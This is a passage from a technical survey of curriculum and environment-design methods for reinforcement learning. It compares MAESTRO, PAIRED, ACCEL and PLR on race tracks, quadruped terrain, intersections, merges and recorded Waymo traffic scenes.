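| Rival C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Choosing the track and the rival separately, each by its average regret, gives track 3 and rival C, a pairing with a regret of 0.4. The pairing with the highest regret, 0.6, is track 1 and rival A.

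MAESTRO's rivals are frozen copies of the policy from earlier in training. Freezing them matters because a regret estimate against a rival that is still learning soon goes out of date. Each rival has its own buffer of tracks, and training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm picks a rival, usually the one whose buffer contains the track with the highest estimated regret. Every other rival keeps a minimum probability of λ/N, where N is the number of rivals. With five rivals and λ = 0.25, the favourite gets 80% and the others 5% each.
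2. It either replays a track from that rival's buffer or draws a new one at random.
3. The policy races the rival. As in robust PLR, it learns only from replayed tracks.
4. After many races, the algorithm adds a frozen copy of the current policy to the rivals.

The racing version scores pairs by positive value loss and has no learned designer, so MAESTRO avoids PAIRED's main difficulty without solving it.

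Samvelyan compared MAESTRO with six alternatives on 21 Formula One layouts, where the cars could push and block each other. Each alternative combined either random tracks or robust PLR with one of three ways of choosing past or present copies of the policy as rivals. MAESTRO's policies beat all six in head-to-head races and spent less time on the grass. They also did better on average over three circuits than specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the circuit being tested.

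Samvelyan then measured regret on 16 random tracks against each stored rival. The track and the rival with the highest average regret again did not form the highest-regret pair, so the problem in the small example also occurs in real training.

MAESTRO's theoretical guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it requires training to reach equilibrium. The racing game is only approximately zero-sum, because the two cars' returns add up to 1,500 if both complete the lap but to less if one drops out.

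### Evidence from four-legged robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, released in October 2026, tests whether these findings hold in another control task. The researchers trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 ways of choosing terrain, five runs each. Eight parameters set the slopes, stairs, gaps, blocks and bumps. The policy cannot see the ground, and an attempt succeeds if the robot travels far enough without falling.

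The benchmark makes terrain easier by moving every parameter towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

At d = 0.1, a 15-degree slope becomes 1.5 degrees. One control method trains on random terrain at d = 0.1 throughout, without scoring or replaying any of it. The "terrain ladder" in the table is a curriculum used in robotics that raises the difficulty when at least half of the attempts succeed and lowers it when the robots don't get far.

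The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Mild terrain means random terrain at d = 0.25, and new terrain means structured types that no method trained on.

| Method | Go1, mild | Go1, new | Go2, new | Spot, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 35 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Easy randomization (d = 0.1) | 62 | 39 | 24 | 8 |
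| Terrain ladder | 62 | 46 | 28 | 12 |
| Robust PLR | 46 | 38 | 24 | 10 |
| ACCEL | 54 | 45 | 33 | 17 |
| PAIRED | 29 | 37 | 10 | 15 |
| PAIRED, one-way imitation | 30 | 37 | 8 | 15 |
| PAIRED, two-way imitation | 25 | 21 | 0 | 23 |
| PAIRED's score with ACCEL's edits | 33 | 41 | 30 | 21 |

On mild terrain, PAIRED did worse than robust PLR on four of the five robots and worse than domain randomization on three. It looks better on new terrain, where it beat domain randomization on three robots. One-way imitation changed PAIRED's success on mild terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points on any robot. Two-way imitation, the best performer on race tracks, almost never succeeded on Go2 but did best of all 14 methods on Spot.

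In the terrain runs, PAIRED was still weak even though its designer had an exploration bonus (weight 0.1), the most effective fix on the race tracks. The designer also chose all eight terrain parameters in one step, so the delayed reward from placing 12 control points on the race tracks can't fully explain PAIRED's weakness.

The last row helps separate the effect of the score from the effect of the search for terrain. ACCEL and this version of PAIRED start from equally easy terrain and edit it in the same way, but ACCEL scores it by positive value loss and PAIRED by the gap between two learners. ACCEL did better on mild terrain for all five robots, by 20 points on Go1 and 29 on Google's Barkour robot, and on new terrain for three of the five. With the maze results, this suggests that the gap between two learners is often a poor guide to what the policy should practise.

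Easy terrain accounts for a large part of ACCEL's apparent gain over domain randomization. On Go1's mild terrain, a control that randomizes only easy terrain scored 27 points higher than ordinary randomization and beat ACCEL, though this test favours the control because mild terrain is close to what it trained on. On new terrain, the control achieved between a quarter and three fifths of ACCEL's gain on four robots, and did worse than ordinary randomization on Spot. This divides up the gain only roughly, because ACCEL starts with easy terrain and moves on, while the control stays with it.

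Practice on easy terrain also helped on the hardest terrain. On Go1, domain randomization succeeded in only 4% of attempts on full-difficulty terrain, even though it had trained there, compared with 13% for easy randomization and 19% for the terrain ladder.

Some of that terrain may be impossible. The benchmark reports success both on all full-difficulty terrain and on the part that at least one trained policy crossed. The two figures imply that about half of the terrain on Go2 and about 40% on Barkour was never crossed by any trained policy. These failures don't prove that the terrain is impossible, but starting with easy terrain is a simple way to spend less training time on it without estimating regret.

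### From tracks and terrain to traffic

PAIRED's score should have the same weakness in traffic, because the estimated regret for dense traffic stays low while neither driver can merge there. A protagonist that falls behind may find it even harder to recover than on a race track if it receives a reward only when it completes the merge.

An exploration bonus is easy to add to a designer of traffic scenarios, but more varied traffic can include more merges with no gap, a problem that might not show up on race tracks. Imitation suits merges because the protagonist can copy an antagonist that gets through. However, the effect of imitation varied so much between race cars, mazes and robots that engineers would have to test it on their own task. With either method, training a second driver takes much more computation. In the robot benchmark, PAIRED and its variants simulated twice as many steps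 and took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long.

Starting with simple scenarios is the easiest idea to borrow, but traffic has no exact equivalent of flat ground. Removing cars usually makes a merge easier, but the policy gets no practice at finding a gap on an empty motorway.

MAESTRO's method of choosing tracks and opponents in pairs applies more directly to motorway driving. A short ramp may be easy when the other drivers leave room and very hard when they close up, so a designer should choose the road and the drivers together. MAESTRO's opponents are less suitable because they learned to win races, while people on a motorway sometimes compete for a gap and sometimes give way. Samvelyan leaves such mixtures of competition and cooperation to future work.

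## Generating intersection and merging scenarios

At an intersection or a merge, the designer has to choose the other road users as well as the road. Many of them react to the learning car, whereas a race track stays the same however the car drives. Two groups have tried regret-based designers at simulated intersections. Brunnbauer and colleagues used one that chooses five settings in a scenario template, and Abouelazm and colleagues used one that adds, removes and alters individual vehicles.

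### What other drivers change

Traffic scenarios have both discrete parameters, such as the number of cars, and continuous ones, such as their speed. A designer can raise a car's speed slightly and check whether the scenario becomes more useful. But if the only traffic-light setting is whether drivers obey the lights, the designer can't adjust it gradually, and changing it may turn an easy crossing into a crash.

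A designer can also produce scenes that make no sense, with one car inside another or a lorry on the pavement. Abouelazm and colleagues' road graph avoids such positions without the mask that an image-based design would need. A scenario may still be unwinnable, though. Mei and colleagues point out that another driver's path can be reasonable for that driver and still leave the learning car no way to avoid a collision, as in a sudden rear-end crash from a blind spot.

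Reactions matter most for regret. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, modelled them with a single number. Their cars are 4 metres long and drive at about 5 metres per second, sometimes less than 2 metres apart, so the learning car may be able to merge only if someone slows down. Each driver has a cooperation level c between 0 and 1, and yields if

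T_merge < c × T_main

where T_merge is the time the merging car needs to reach the merge point and T_main is the time the other driver needs. Suppose the merging car is 3 seconds away and the other driver 5 seconds away. A driver with c = 0.7 yields, because 3 is less than 3.5. A driver with c = 0.5 carries on as if the merging car were not there.

Two merges with identical positions and speeds can therefore differ in whether they are winnable. The outcome also depends on how the policy drives. If the car speeds up and is 2 seconds away, the driver with c = 0.5 also yields, because 2 is less than 2.5. So a merge can look impossible in the records of a hesitant policy even though a bolder policy could complete it quite easily.

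The policy cannot observe the drivers' cooperation levels c directly, so some of its regret comes from being unable to predict which drivers will yield. In 1,000 test merges, a policy that received only positions and speeds collided 2% of the time. The rate was about 0.6% both for a policy that also received the cooperation levels and for one that estimated them from how the drivers moved. Most of this regret is therefore avoidable, because the policy can estimate the levels from motion, unlike the regret at a junction where a lorry hides the crossing road.

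### A scenario template and a black-box optimizer

Brunnbauer and colleagues built MATS-Gym, a framework for training driving policies in CARLA. Engineers describe a type of scene in Scenic, a language for scenario templates, and leave some details open. In the intersection scene described earlier, the designer sets the learning car's route and four details of the surrounding traffic. Brunnbauer and colleagues call this the first use of unsupervised environment design in autonomous driving.

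Their method starts from REPAIRED but has no antagonist and no neural network as designer. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm either replays a stored scenario or takes new settings from Optuna, a general-purpose optimizer.
2. The policy drives the scenario, and PPO updates it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret with MaxMC and updates the replay buffer.
4. If the scenario was new, the optimizer receives its settings and its score, and uses them to choose later settings.

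Optuna is a black-box optimizer, so it needs only a score for each proposed scenario. This suits a problem with five settings, and it avoids the delayed reward that comes with training a network to place 12 control points one at a time. But the policy changes during training, so old scores become misleading. The replay buffer corrects for this by revisiting scenarios with old scores. In the algorithm as printed, the optimizer receives scores only for new scenarios, so its old scores are never corrected.

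Step 2 differs from REPAIRED, which is listed with updates on new scenarios turned off in the documentation of *Dual Curriculum Design*, a code library for these methods. In Brunnbauer and colleagues' published algorithm, the policy learns from both new and replayed scenarios, so robust PLR's guarantee does not apply. REPAIRED's own guarantee would still hold with some training on new scenarios, but only if the designer that proposes them maximizes true regret, which an optimizer does not do while it is still trying out settings.

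Brunnbauer and colleagues compared the method with PLR and domain randomization. They trained policies with each method in three runs of 150,000 steps, then tested them on 12 held-out scenarios with various manoeuvres and amounts of traffic. This is a small experiment; the race-track policies trained for 5 million steps.

The designer soon moved towards easier scenes, in which the car went straight and met fewer, more careful drivers. Training returns rose above those of the other two methods, but easier scenes would raise them even if the policy learned nothing. On the held-out scenarios, all three methods did about equally well early on. Later, performance dropped less with the new method and PLR than with randomization. The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, and they do not clearly show that the optimizer improved on PLR's random draws.

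Brunnbauer and colleagues interpret the move to easier scenes as the designer adapting to a beginner. That may be right, but the regret estimate could also have caused the move. Their policy earns reward throughout the drive for progress along the route and for driving close to the target speed. As on the race tracks, MaxMC is misleading with such rewards if it averages over every step, as their printed formula does.

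Suppose the car earns 1 point per step, without discounting, and the predictions are accurate. On an empty crossing, the policy always finishes in 100 steps and earns 100 points. The predicted remaining return falls from 100 to 0 during the drive while the highest return stays at 100, so the average difference is about 50, although the true regret is 0. On a busy crossing that a better driver could complete for 100 points, the policy always crashes after 20 steps. The estimate there is only about 10, although the true regret is 80. A designer using this formula would therefore choose the empty crossing.

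If the CARLA experiment used the formula as printed, its designer had an incentive to favor easy crossings regardless of the policy's ability. A longer run could help show whether this incentive or a real curriculum explains the easy crossings, because a real curriculum should return to busy crossings once the policy can handle quiet ones.

The reward also has no penalty for collisions, so a car that crashes halfway through the intersection earns more than one that stops at the entrance and never moves again. Regret under this reward therefore measures lost progress much better than it measures danger.

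### Editing the traffic on a road graph

The designer in Abouelazm and colleagues' experiment has far more freedom. If a road graph has 40 free nodes and each can be empty or hold a car, a motorcycle or an obstacle, there are 4⁴⁰ possible placements. That is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of possible control-point sequences for a race track.

To build each new scenario, a random generator first picks a road layout, gives the learning car a start and a destination, places the other road users and obstacles, and then sets the other drivers' destinations, speeds and positions within the lane. It chooses destinations by following the edges of the road graph, so they are always reachable by road. Obstacles such as parked cars and rubbish containers make the other drivers swerve, which gives the policy more behaviour to react to.

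An editor based on ACCEL then makes two random changes to scenarios that the policy has just practised. It can change the learning car's destination, change another vehicle's type or speed, or add or remove a road user. As in ACCEL, positive value loss determines which scenarios enter the 1,000-scenario buffer. The policy learns only from this buffer, as in robust PLR but unlike in the printed MATS-Gym algorithm.

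The algorithm replays and edits stored scenarios in 80% of rounds and draws new ones in the rest. Estimated regret determines 70% of the replay probability and staleness determines 30%. The 2021 race-track experiment used the opposite weights, so this study is a stronger test of the regret estimate.

The policy's task is also more realistic than in CarRacing. The policy receives a forward camera image of 256 by 256 pixels and the car's speed and acceleration. It outputs a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, which a conventional planner turns into a path. The intersections have no traffic lights, so drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first.

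Abouelazm and colleagues tested the policies at intersections not used for training. Density is the number of road users and obstacles in a scenario as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Success, randomization | Success, replay and editing | Collisions, randomization | Collisions, replay and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | 55% | 68% | 45% | 32% |
| 100% | 35% | 56% | 65% | 44% |

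The new method reduced collisions by roughly 30% at every density, even though the car drove faster on average than under randomization. At full density, it averaged 2.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 under randomization.

The collision rates are still very high. Success and collision rates add up to 100% in every row for both methods, so every failure was a crash rather than a timeout. A policy that crashes in 44% of crossings is nowhere near fit for a real road, although some of the scenarios it failed may have been unwinnable.

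The replay method also learned faster than randomization. At 75% density, it reached 58% success after one million updates, while randomization reached 55% after two million. At full density, the figures were 50% and 35%. These comparisons count only policy updates, but the replay method also has to drive new and edited scenarios to score them. If it edits each replayed scenario once and all batches are the same size, it drives 2.25 scenarios for every one it learns from, so one million updates would take a little more simulation than two million under randomization. Even with that extra simulation counted, the replay method was about level with randomization at 75% density and well ahead at full density.

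The test traffic came from random draws much like those used in training with randomization, which gave randomization an advantage. This makes the result more convincing, but it also makes this a modest test of transfer, since only the intersections were new. Abouelazm and colleagues do not report how many training runs the figures come from. The 9-point lead at half density could easily shrink with a different random seed, though the 21-point lead at full density is more likely to persist.

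### What the missing comparisons leave open

Abouelazm et al. and Brunnbauer et al. showed that adaptive selection can beat randomization in traffic. Neither group tested a minimax designer or PAIRED, so their results don't show that regret is the reason.

A minimax designer with the same buffer and editor might have done nearly as well, as it probably would on race tracks. Or it might have filled the buffer with scenarios in which other cars hit the learning car before it could react. Neither study counted the unwinnable scenarios in its training data, so there is no direct evidence of how well either regret estimate filtered them out. *ScenePilot* (2026) addresses this problem more directly. It trains the other vehicles to create conflicts that a fixed driving policy cannot handle and uses a separate physics-based signal to keep those conflicts feasible.

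More practice in dense traffic could also explain some of the improvement. The number of road users in Abouelazm and colleagues' training scenarios rose gradually and ended up higher than under randomization. They did not test this explanation with a control that simply raised the density on a schedule. Their buffer started with random scenarios, so it lacked the deliberately easy start that helped ACCEL on other tasks.

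Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Driven Automated Curriculum Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections*, made that comparison in highway-env, a simpler simulator. Their designer chooses only the number of other cars, from zero to six. It treats the seven options as arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The probability of choosing i cars is

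pᵢ = 0.8 × e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ) + 0.2/7

The weight wᵢ goes up when the policy earns a high reward with i cars and down when it earns a low one. The last term gives every option at least a 2.9% chance.

This designer looks for high reward, the opposite of what a minimax designer does. That rule alone could keep the policy on empty roads forever. Peng and colleagues prevent this by making the reward for success and the penalty for a crash grow with the square of the number of cars. Once the policy can cope with heavy traffic, it earns the most reward there. After about 5,000 episodes, the designer chose six cars most of the time.

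| Training method | Success, empty road | Success, three cars | Success, six cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six cars | 77.5% | 75.5% | 64.5% |
| Random number of cars | 100% | 79% | 67.5% |
| Hand-made curriculum | 100% | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| Bandit | 100% | 86.5% | 75.5% |

The policy trained only with six cars did worst even when tested with six cars, so training in dense traffic alone was not enough. On an empty road, it ran out of time in 22.5% of attempts. The hand-made curriculum did better than choosing the number of cars at random, and the bandit did better still.

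Each figure comes from 200 test drives, so the bandit's lead over the hand-made curriculum with six cars is ten drives. That difference could be due to chance, although the four methods ranked in the same order for every number of cars from one to six. The experiment suggests that a designer can produce a useful traffic curriculum without estimating regret. This approach requires engineers to know in advance what makes a crossing hard, which is easier with one parameter than with a whole road graph.

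### Other drivers that learn to help or obstruct

In the intersection studies so far, the other cars follow fixed driving rules. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, trained the other cars as well. A setting λ, between 1 and −1, determines how each of them treats the learning car. Except when λ is close to 0, another car's reward is

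(1 − K) × max(0.1, 1 − |λ|) × its own driving reward + K × λ × the learning car's reward

K equals e^(−d²/50), where d is the distance between the two cars. It is about 0.61 at 5 metres and 0.01 at 15 metres, so only nearby cars have much incentive to help or obstruct the learning car. A nearby car earns more reward when the learning car does well if λ is 1, and when the learning car does badly if λ is −1. With λ at −1, the nearby car is close to a minimax designer that acts during the drive instead of before it.

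The curriculum begins with helpful traffic. It makes the traffic more hostile when the learning car succeeds in over 75% of episodes, and less hostile when success drops below 25%. Like learnability, this keeps training away from scenarios that are too easy or too hard, but it doesn't require scoring each scenario.

Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues compared the policy trained with the curriculum to one trained in CARLA's ordinary rule-based traffic. In helpful traffic at unfamiliar intersections, the curriculum policy succeeded in 65% of episodes and the other policy in 43%. In the most hostile traffic, the two were almost equal, at 40% and 41%.

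In rule-based traffic, the curriculum policy succeeded in 72% of episodes and collided in 21%. The policy trained in that traffic succeeded in 76%, collided in 3% and ran out of time in 18%. The researchers call the curriculum policy safer in this setting, but by their own figures it collided seven times as often. It was also faster, averaging 2.2 metres per second compared with 1.35.

The slower policy had learned to wait until every other car had left the intersection. The researchers consider this a flaw, and it would be one on a road that never clears. Still, many engineers would prefer a car that sometimes waits too long to one that crashes in a fifth of its crossings. Success rate alone is not enough to choose between the policies, because timeouts and crashes both count as failures.

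This study doesn't have a minimax baseline either, because it did not include a policy trained only against hostile traffic. It also cannot show how many of the crashes in hostile traffic were avoidable.

### Merging and the policy that stood still

There appears to be no published regret-based environment designer for merging, even in the common simulators highway-env, SMARTS and MetaDrive. Researchers have mostly used hand-made curricula, and an early one shows why merging needs a curriculum.

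When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy directly in dense traffic in 2019, it learned to stay still in the merge lane, so it avoided every collision but never merged. The reward helps explain this, since the policy received 1 for reaching a point 50 metres beyond the merge, −1 for a collision, and 0 for standing still.

At 5 metres per second, the last 50 metres take 10 seconds, or 20 time steps. With their discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps later is worth only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, at the moment of merging. If p is the chance of merging safely and any crash happens at the merge point, trying is better than standing still only if

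0.36p > 1 − p

This requires a success probability p above about 0.74. A policy early in training succeeds far less often, so it learns to stop trying and then gets no practice.

The researchers started with 5 to 12 cars on a 150-metre road, which included some light traffic, then moved on to dense traffic with 10 to 14 cars. They considered also rewarding the car for moving forward, but found the curriculum more practical because a more complicated reward needs a lot of tuning.

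Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenarios make a policy over-cautious, but in the 2019 experiment solvable ones did too. Dense traffic produced a frozen policy, even though policies trained with the curriculum later merged successfully in that traffic. A policy that doesn't move may therefore have been trained on scenarios that were too hard at the start rather than impossible.

A minimax designer would probably make this worse. While the beginner policy was still attempting to merge, the designer would choose the dense traffic where the policy crashed most, pushing it towards standing still. A regret-based designer would ideally take into account that a better driver could merge. But once the policy stands still every time, MaxMC, positive value loss and learnability all fall to about zero, as in the earlier hard-merge example. A designer using these scores would drop the dense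 merges and favour lighter traffic, where an occasional attempt succeeds. This resembles the hand-made curriculum and would work for the same reason, provided that dense merges returned to the buffer later.

Bouton and colleagues' next curriculum changed the other drivers instead of their number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020), a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the learning car has to squeeze into slow traffic with gaps of 1 to 6 metres. The curriculum has five stages:

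1. A merging policy trains among drivers that follow hand-written rules.
2. A policy for cars in the other lane trains among the rule-based drivers and the first merging policy.
3. A new merging policy trains among a random mix of all the earlier drivers.
4. The other lane gets a new policy in the same way.
5. A final merging policy trains among everyone so far.

This resembles MAESTRO's use of frozen rivals, but the order is fixed and regret is not estimated. The merging policies from stages 1, 3 and 5 all succeeded in more than 90% of test merges. The stage 1 policy handled the more advanced drivers less well than the other two, and stage 5 brought little improvement over stage 3. The collision rate stayed above 2% throughout, so the researchers proposed adding an emergency braking system.

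Hand-made schedules remain common. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) trained its policies in easy, then medium, then hard traffic. They averaged 22 metres per second in hard traffic, compared with 18 for policies trained there from scratch. *MAPPO-PIS* (2024) also used a curriculum for its hard setting, which had three to six connected automated cars and as many human-driven ones. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) raises the number of vehicles and the share of lane changes near the end of training, once the policy has learned basic driving.

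The 2019 and 2021 studies compare their curricula with training directly in dense traffic, which is a weak baseline. In Peng and colleagues' intersection experiment, training with a random number of cars worked better. Tests of a regret-based designer for merging should therefore include randomized traffic, a simple density schedule, and a minimax designer as baselines.

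## Choosing among recorded traffic scenes at large scale

In August 2026, Koprulu and colleagues applied PLR to recorded traffic and compared it with two simple rules based on traffic density, a comparison the CARLA studies did not make. Their method, CL4AD, chooses among as many as 80,000 real scenes and trains for two billion steps, far more than in the CARLA experiments.

Researchers had already tried giving some recorded scenes more weight than others. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* describes a planner that learned by imitating recorded driving and did as well with 10% of the data as with all of it. That method predicts how difficult each situation is and builds a curriculum from the predictions. CL4AD instead keeps updating its ranking of scenes as the policy changes.

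### One policy for every car

CL4AD runs in a simulator that Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues introduced in *GPUDrive* (2024). The simulator runs on a graphics processor and can compute over a million steps of driving per second. Each scene comes from a nine-second Waymo recording and has a map and a starting position for every car. A car's goal is its last recorded position. On average, about 11 cars per scene have to move more than 2 metres to reach their goals, but the number varies widely.

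Training uses self-play, with one policy driving every car from that car's own view of the surrounding 50 metres. CL4AD leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Ten times a second, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles for each car. A car receives a reward of 1 for coming within 2 metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Neither failure ends the episode, so a car can crash and still count as successful.

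The simulator runs 800 scenes at once and replaces them every two million steps. Each time, PLR either draws unused scenes or replays old ones, with equal probability, until no unused scenes are left. The policy learns from both, as in the original PLR.

For CL4AD, Koprulu and colleagues made the buffer large enough for the whole training set and set the temperature β to 2 or 4, compared with 0.1 to 1 in earlier work. With 1,000 scenes and a temperature of 4, the highest-ranked tenth gets about 18% of the score-based draws, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. At a temperature of 0.1, the top scene alone would get 99.9%. CL4AD therefore weights sampling only mildly toward high-scoring scenes.

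### Scoring a scene with many cars

Most of the scores are averages over the cars in a scene. For MaxMC, CL4AD records each car's best return in each scene, computes the usual score for every car and averages the results. Learnability is not averaged this way because its success rate already covers all the cars.

Because scenes finish at different times, CL4AD scores each episode as soon as its last car has finished, then frees the memory without waiting for the other 799 scenes. If a scene runs several times before the next replacement, CL4AD averages its scores. This scoring adds only about 1% to the training time because it uses driving that the policy does anyway.

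With self-play, one car's improvement can make a scene harder for another. Suppose car A used to hesitate at the end of a slip road while car B drove past. Once the policy learns to merge promptly, A reaches the merge point at the same time as B, and B crashes. A's regret falls but B's rises, so the scene keeps a high score. Koprulu and colleagues argue that this gives the policy a lasting supply of useful scenes, especially in dense traffic, where more cars affect one another. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training against traffic that stays the same.

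This effect also makes old scores unreliable. Each policy update uses over half a million steps and changes how every car drives. With MaxMC, a car's best return may come from an early episode in which its neighbours barely moved, and the car may be unable to achieve that return now that they drive properly. The high temperature limits the harm, because no single scene can take up much of the training.

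### Results with 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes

Koprulu and colleagues measured how soon each method reached a 99% success rate in scenes it had not trained on. The savings below are relative to domain randomization, which here means drawing recorded scenes uniformly.

| Training scenes | Test scenes | Runs per method | Saving with PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 3 | 77% of wall-clock time |
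| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | over 55% of steps |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 72% of steps |

With 1,000 scenes, PLR reached 99% success a billion steps earlier than randomization. If time is proportional to steps, it needed about 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion, or 9 hours instead of 39 on the hardware used. On a smaller graphics processor that ran 100 scenes at once, PLR reached 99% with 67% fewer steps.

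The best score for choosing scenes depended on how many scenes there were. With 10,000, the saving came from MaxMC and from a score that compares the policy's actions with those of the recorded drivers. With 80,000, it came from learnability.

Koprulu and colleagues also tested four fixed rules, which favoured scenes with the most cars, the fewest cars, the highest average speed or the greatest distance between cars. With 1,000 scenes, PLR reached the same success rate 40% sooner than the fewest-cars rule and 66% sooner than the most-cars rule. If these percentages are comparable with the 77% for randomization, both rules also beat randomization, even though they favour opposite scenes. So part of PLR's gain might come from practising some scenes more than others, regardless of which ones. This is uncertain, because they also report that the most-cars rule offered no advantage at the smaller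 scales. Testing PLR with random scores would help settle the question, but they do not report such a test.

With 80,000 scenes, the most-cars rule matched PLR, while the other three rules had no advantage. One plausible reason is that PLR's scores are much less up to date at this scale. A full run selects 800 scenes about 1,000 times, so each scene is used about 800 times on average when there are 1,000 scenes, but only about 10 times when there are 80,000. Many scores then reflect how a much earlier version of the policy drove. The most-cars rule avoids this problem because the number of cars in a recording never changes.

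The most-cars rule might even outperform the alternatives if they were compared by hours of training instead of steps. Kazemkhani and colleagues point out that choosing dense scenes increases the number of car steps the simulator produces per second. An engineer with a very large collection of recordings should therefore try this rule first, since it also needs no scores.

Koprulu and colleagues chose PLR's temperature and staleness weight by comparing how quickly policies succeeded at test time. Randomization has no such settings to tune, so this makes PLR's results look stronger than they are. The settings were chosen with 1,000 scenes and reused with 80,000, so the bias should be smaller in the larger set.

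The test drives are also very short. Waymo withholds most of each recording in its public test set, so the goals lie only about one second ahead. A 99% success rate on such short drives is little evidence that a car can get through a whole intersection. PLR also did better than randomization on the training scenes, where the goals are further away, so its faster learning is not just a result of the short test.

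### Which scenes the scores picked

MaxMC was the most reliable regret estimate across the three scales. Mean absolute advantage and positive value loss did worse with 1,000 scenes and improved with 10,000, probably because more varied experience made the value network more accurate. MaxMC also depends partly on that accuracy, because its formula subtracts the network's predictions from the best return, although Koprulu and colleagues say that it does not.

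The way GPUDrive handles collisions can distort those predictions. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, warn that a policy early in training that keeps driving after each crash collects far more penalties than rewards. The value network can then become too pessimistic, and the cars may learn to stay still. Pessimistic predictions raise MaxMC even if the policy has nothing left to learn. PLR uses only the ranking of scenes, so the error matters only if it differs between scenes, which it may well do.

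Mean absolute advantage tended to be high in scenes where cars crashed or left the road. An unexpected collision gives a TD error of around −0.75, which raises mean absolute advantage but not positive value loss. With 1,000 scenes, mean absolute advantage led to only a slightly higher return than randomization.

Selection by regret-based scores shifted towards scenes with more cars than average, while selection by success-based scores shifted towards scenes with fewer. The formula for learnability explains the second trend. Late in training, most cars succeed and a typical scene has at most one failure. One failure among 2 cars gives a success rate p of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25, while one among 20 gives a p of 0.95 and a learnability of about 0.05. The crowded scene therefore ranks much lower, even though the policy may have just as much to learn from it.

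The rankings also changed at different speeds. Over a run with 1,000 scenes, 34 different scenes entered the top ten under MaxMC, compared with 48 to 70 under the other regret-based and success-based scores. A stable ranking could mean that those scenes remained useful, or that an outdated best return kept them at the top.

Koprulu and colleagues tried a stricter version of learnability that counts a car as successful only if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. This is closer to what engineers want, but it learned more slowly than the other PLR variants in that comparison. Early in training, averaging its ranking with MaxMC's worked at least as well as using either score alone. By 1,400 updates, or about 730 million steps, all of these variants reached the same success rate.

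With a smaller buffer that held only 100 of the 1,000 scenes, the policy reached a high success rate sooner but had more collisions and off-road driving during the first 600 updates. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to the policy spending less time on the other scenes, where some of the remaining failures occurred.

### Why choosing scenes did not make driving human-like

Two of the scores in CL4AD favour scenes where the policy drives least like the recorded drivers. Position error measures how far the cars are from their recorded positions, and action error measures how much their steering and acceleration differ from the recorded actions. Both scores sped up learning, probably because early in training the policy is often driving badly when its cars are far from their recorded paths. Neither score made the final policy more human-like than the one trained with randomization.

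Koprulu and colleagues measured this with a standard benchmark. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a policy must reproduce how often people behave in different ways, as well as avoid crashes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the benchmark's three groups of measures, which cover speed and acceleration, interaction with other road users, and keeping to lanes and within road edges.

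The table gives results for the final policies trained on 1,000 scenes. In the one-car test, the policy drives a single car and the others follow their recordings. Higher scores mean closer agreement with human driving.

| Driver | Realism, policy drives all cars | Realism, policy drives one car | Off-road score, one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.999 |
| Randomization | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.804 |
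| PLR, MaxMC | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| PLR, position error | 0.652 | 0.603 | 0.591 |
| PLR, action error | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.478 |
| PLR, learnability | 0.628 | 0.556 | 0.424 |

Every PLR variant scored lower on realism than randomization, mainly because of the road-edge measures. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to uniform sampling staying closer to the distribution of the recorded data. A simpler explanation is that the PLR policies left the road more often, which people in the recordings hardly ever do. The off-road rates in the main test were close to zero, but a car has little chance to leave the road when its goal is one second ahead. Anyone who uses PLR to save training time should check how often the policy leaves the road on longer drives.

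The driving is unrealistic partly because the policy is rewarded for reaching the goal, and that reward is discounted over time. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that such rewards encourage cars to accelerate unnaturally. With CL4AD's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal at step 38 gives a return of 0.68, while reaching it at step 64 gives 0.53. Hurrying therefore increases the return in any scene where it does not cause a crash. If one policy has the highest return in every scene, it also has the highest average return over any mix of those scenes. Changing the mix can help training find that policy sooner, but it cannot give a slower, more human style of driving a higher return.

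Changing the training objective does help. Chang and colleagues rewarded actions that were likely under a model of human driving and penalized differences between the policy's action probabilities and the model's. Realism rose from 0.710 with ordinary self-play to 0.741.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a similar penalty with a model trained on only 30 minutes of human driving. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and the cars took an average of 64 steps to finish instead of 38. Adding more human data did not raise realism further. All these experiments used Waymo recordings, but their set-ups differ, so the changes within each study are more informative than the absolute scores.

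### Faster learning and final performance

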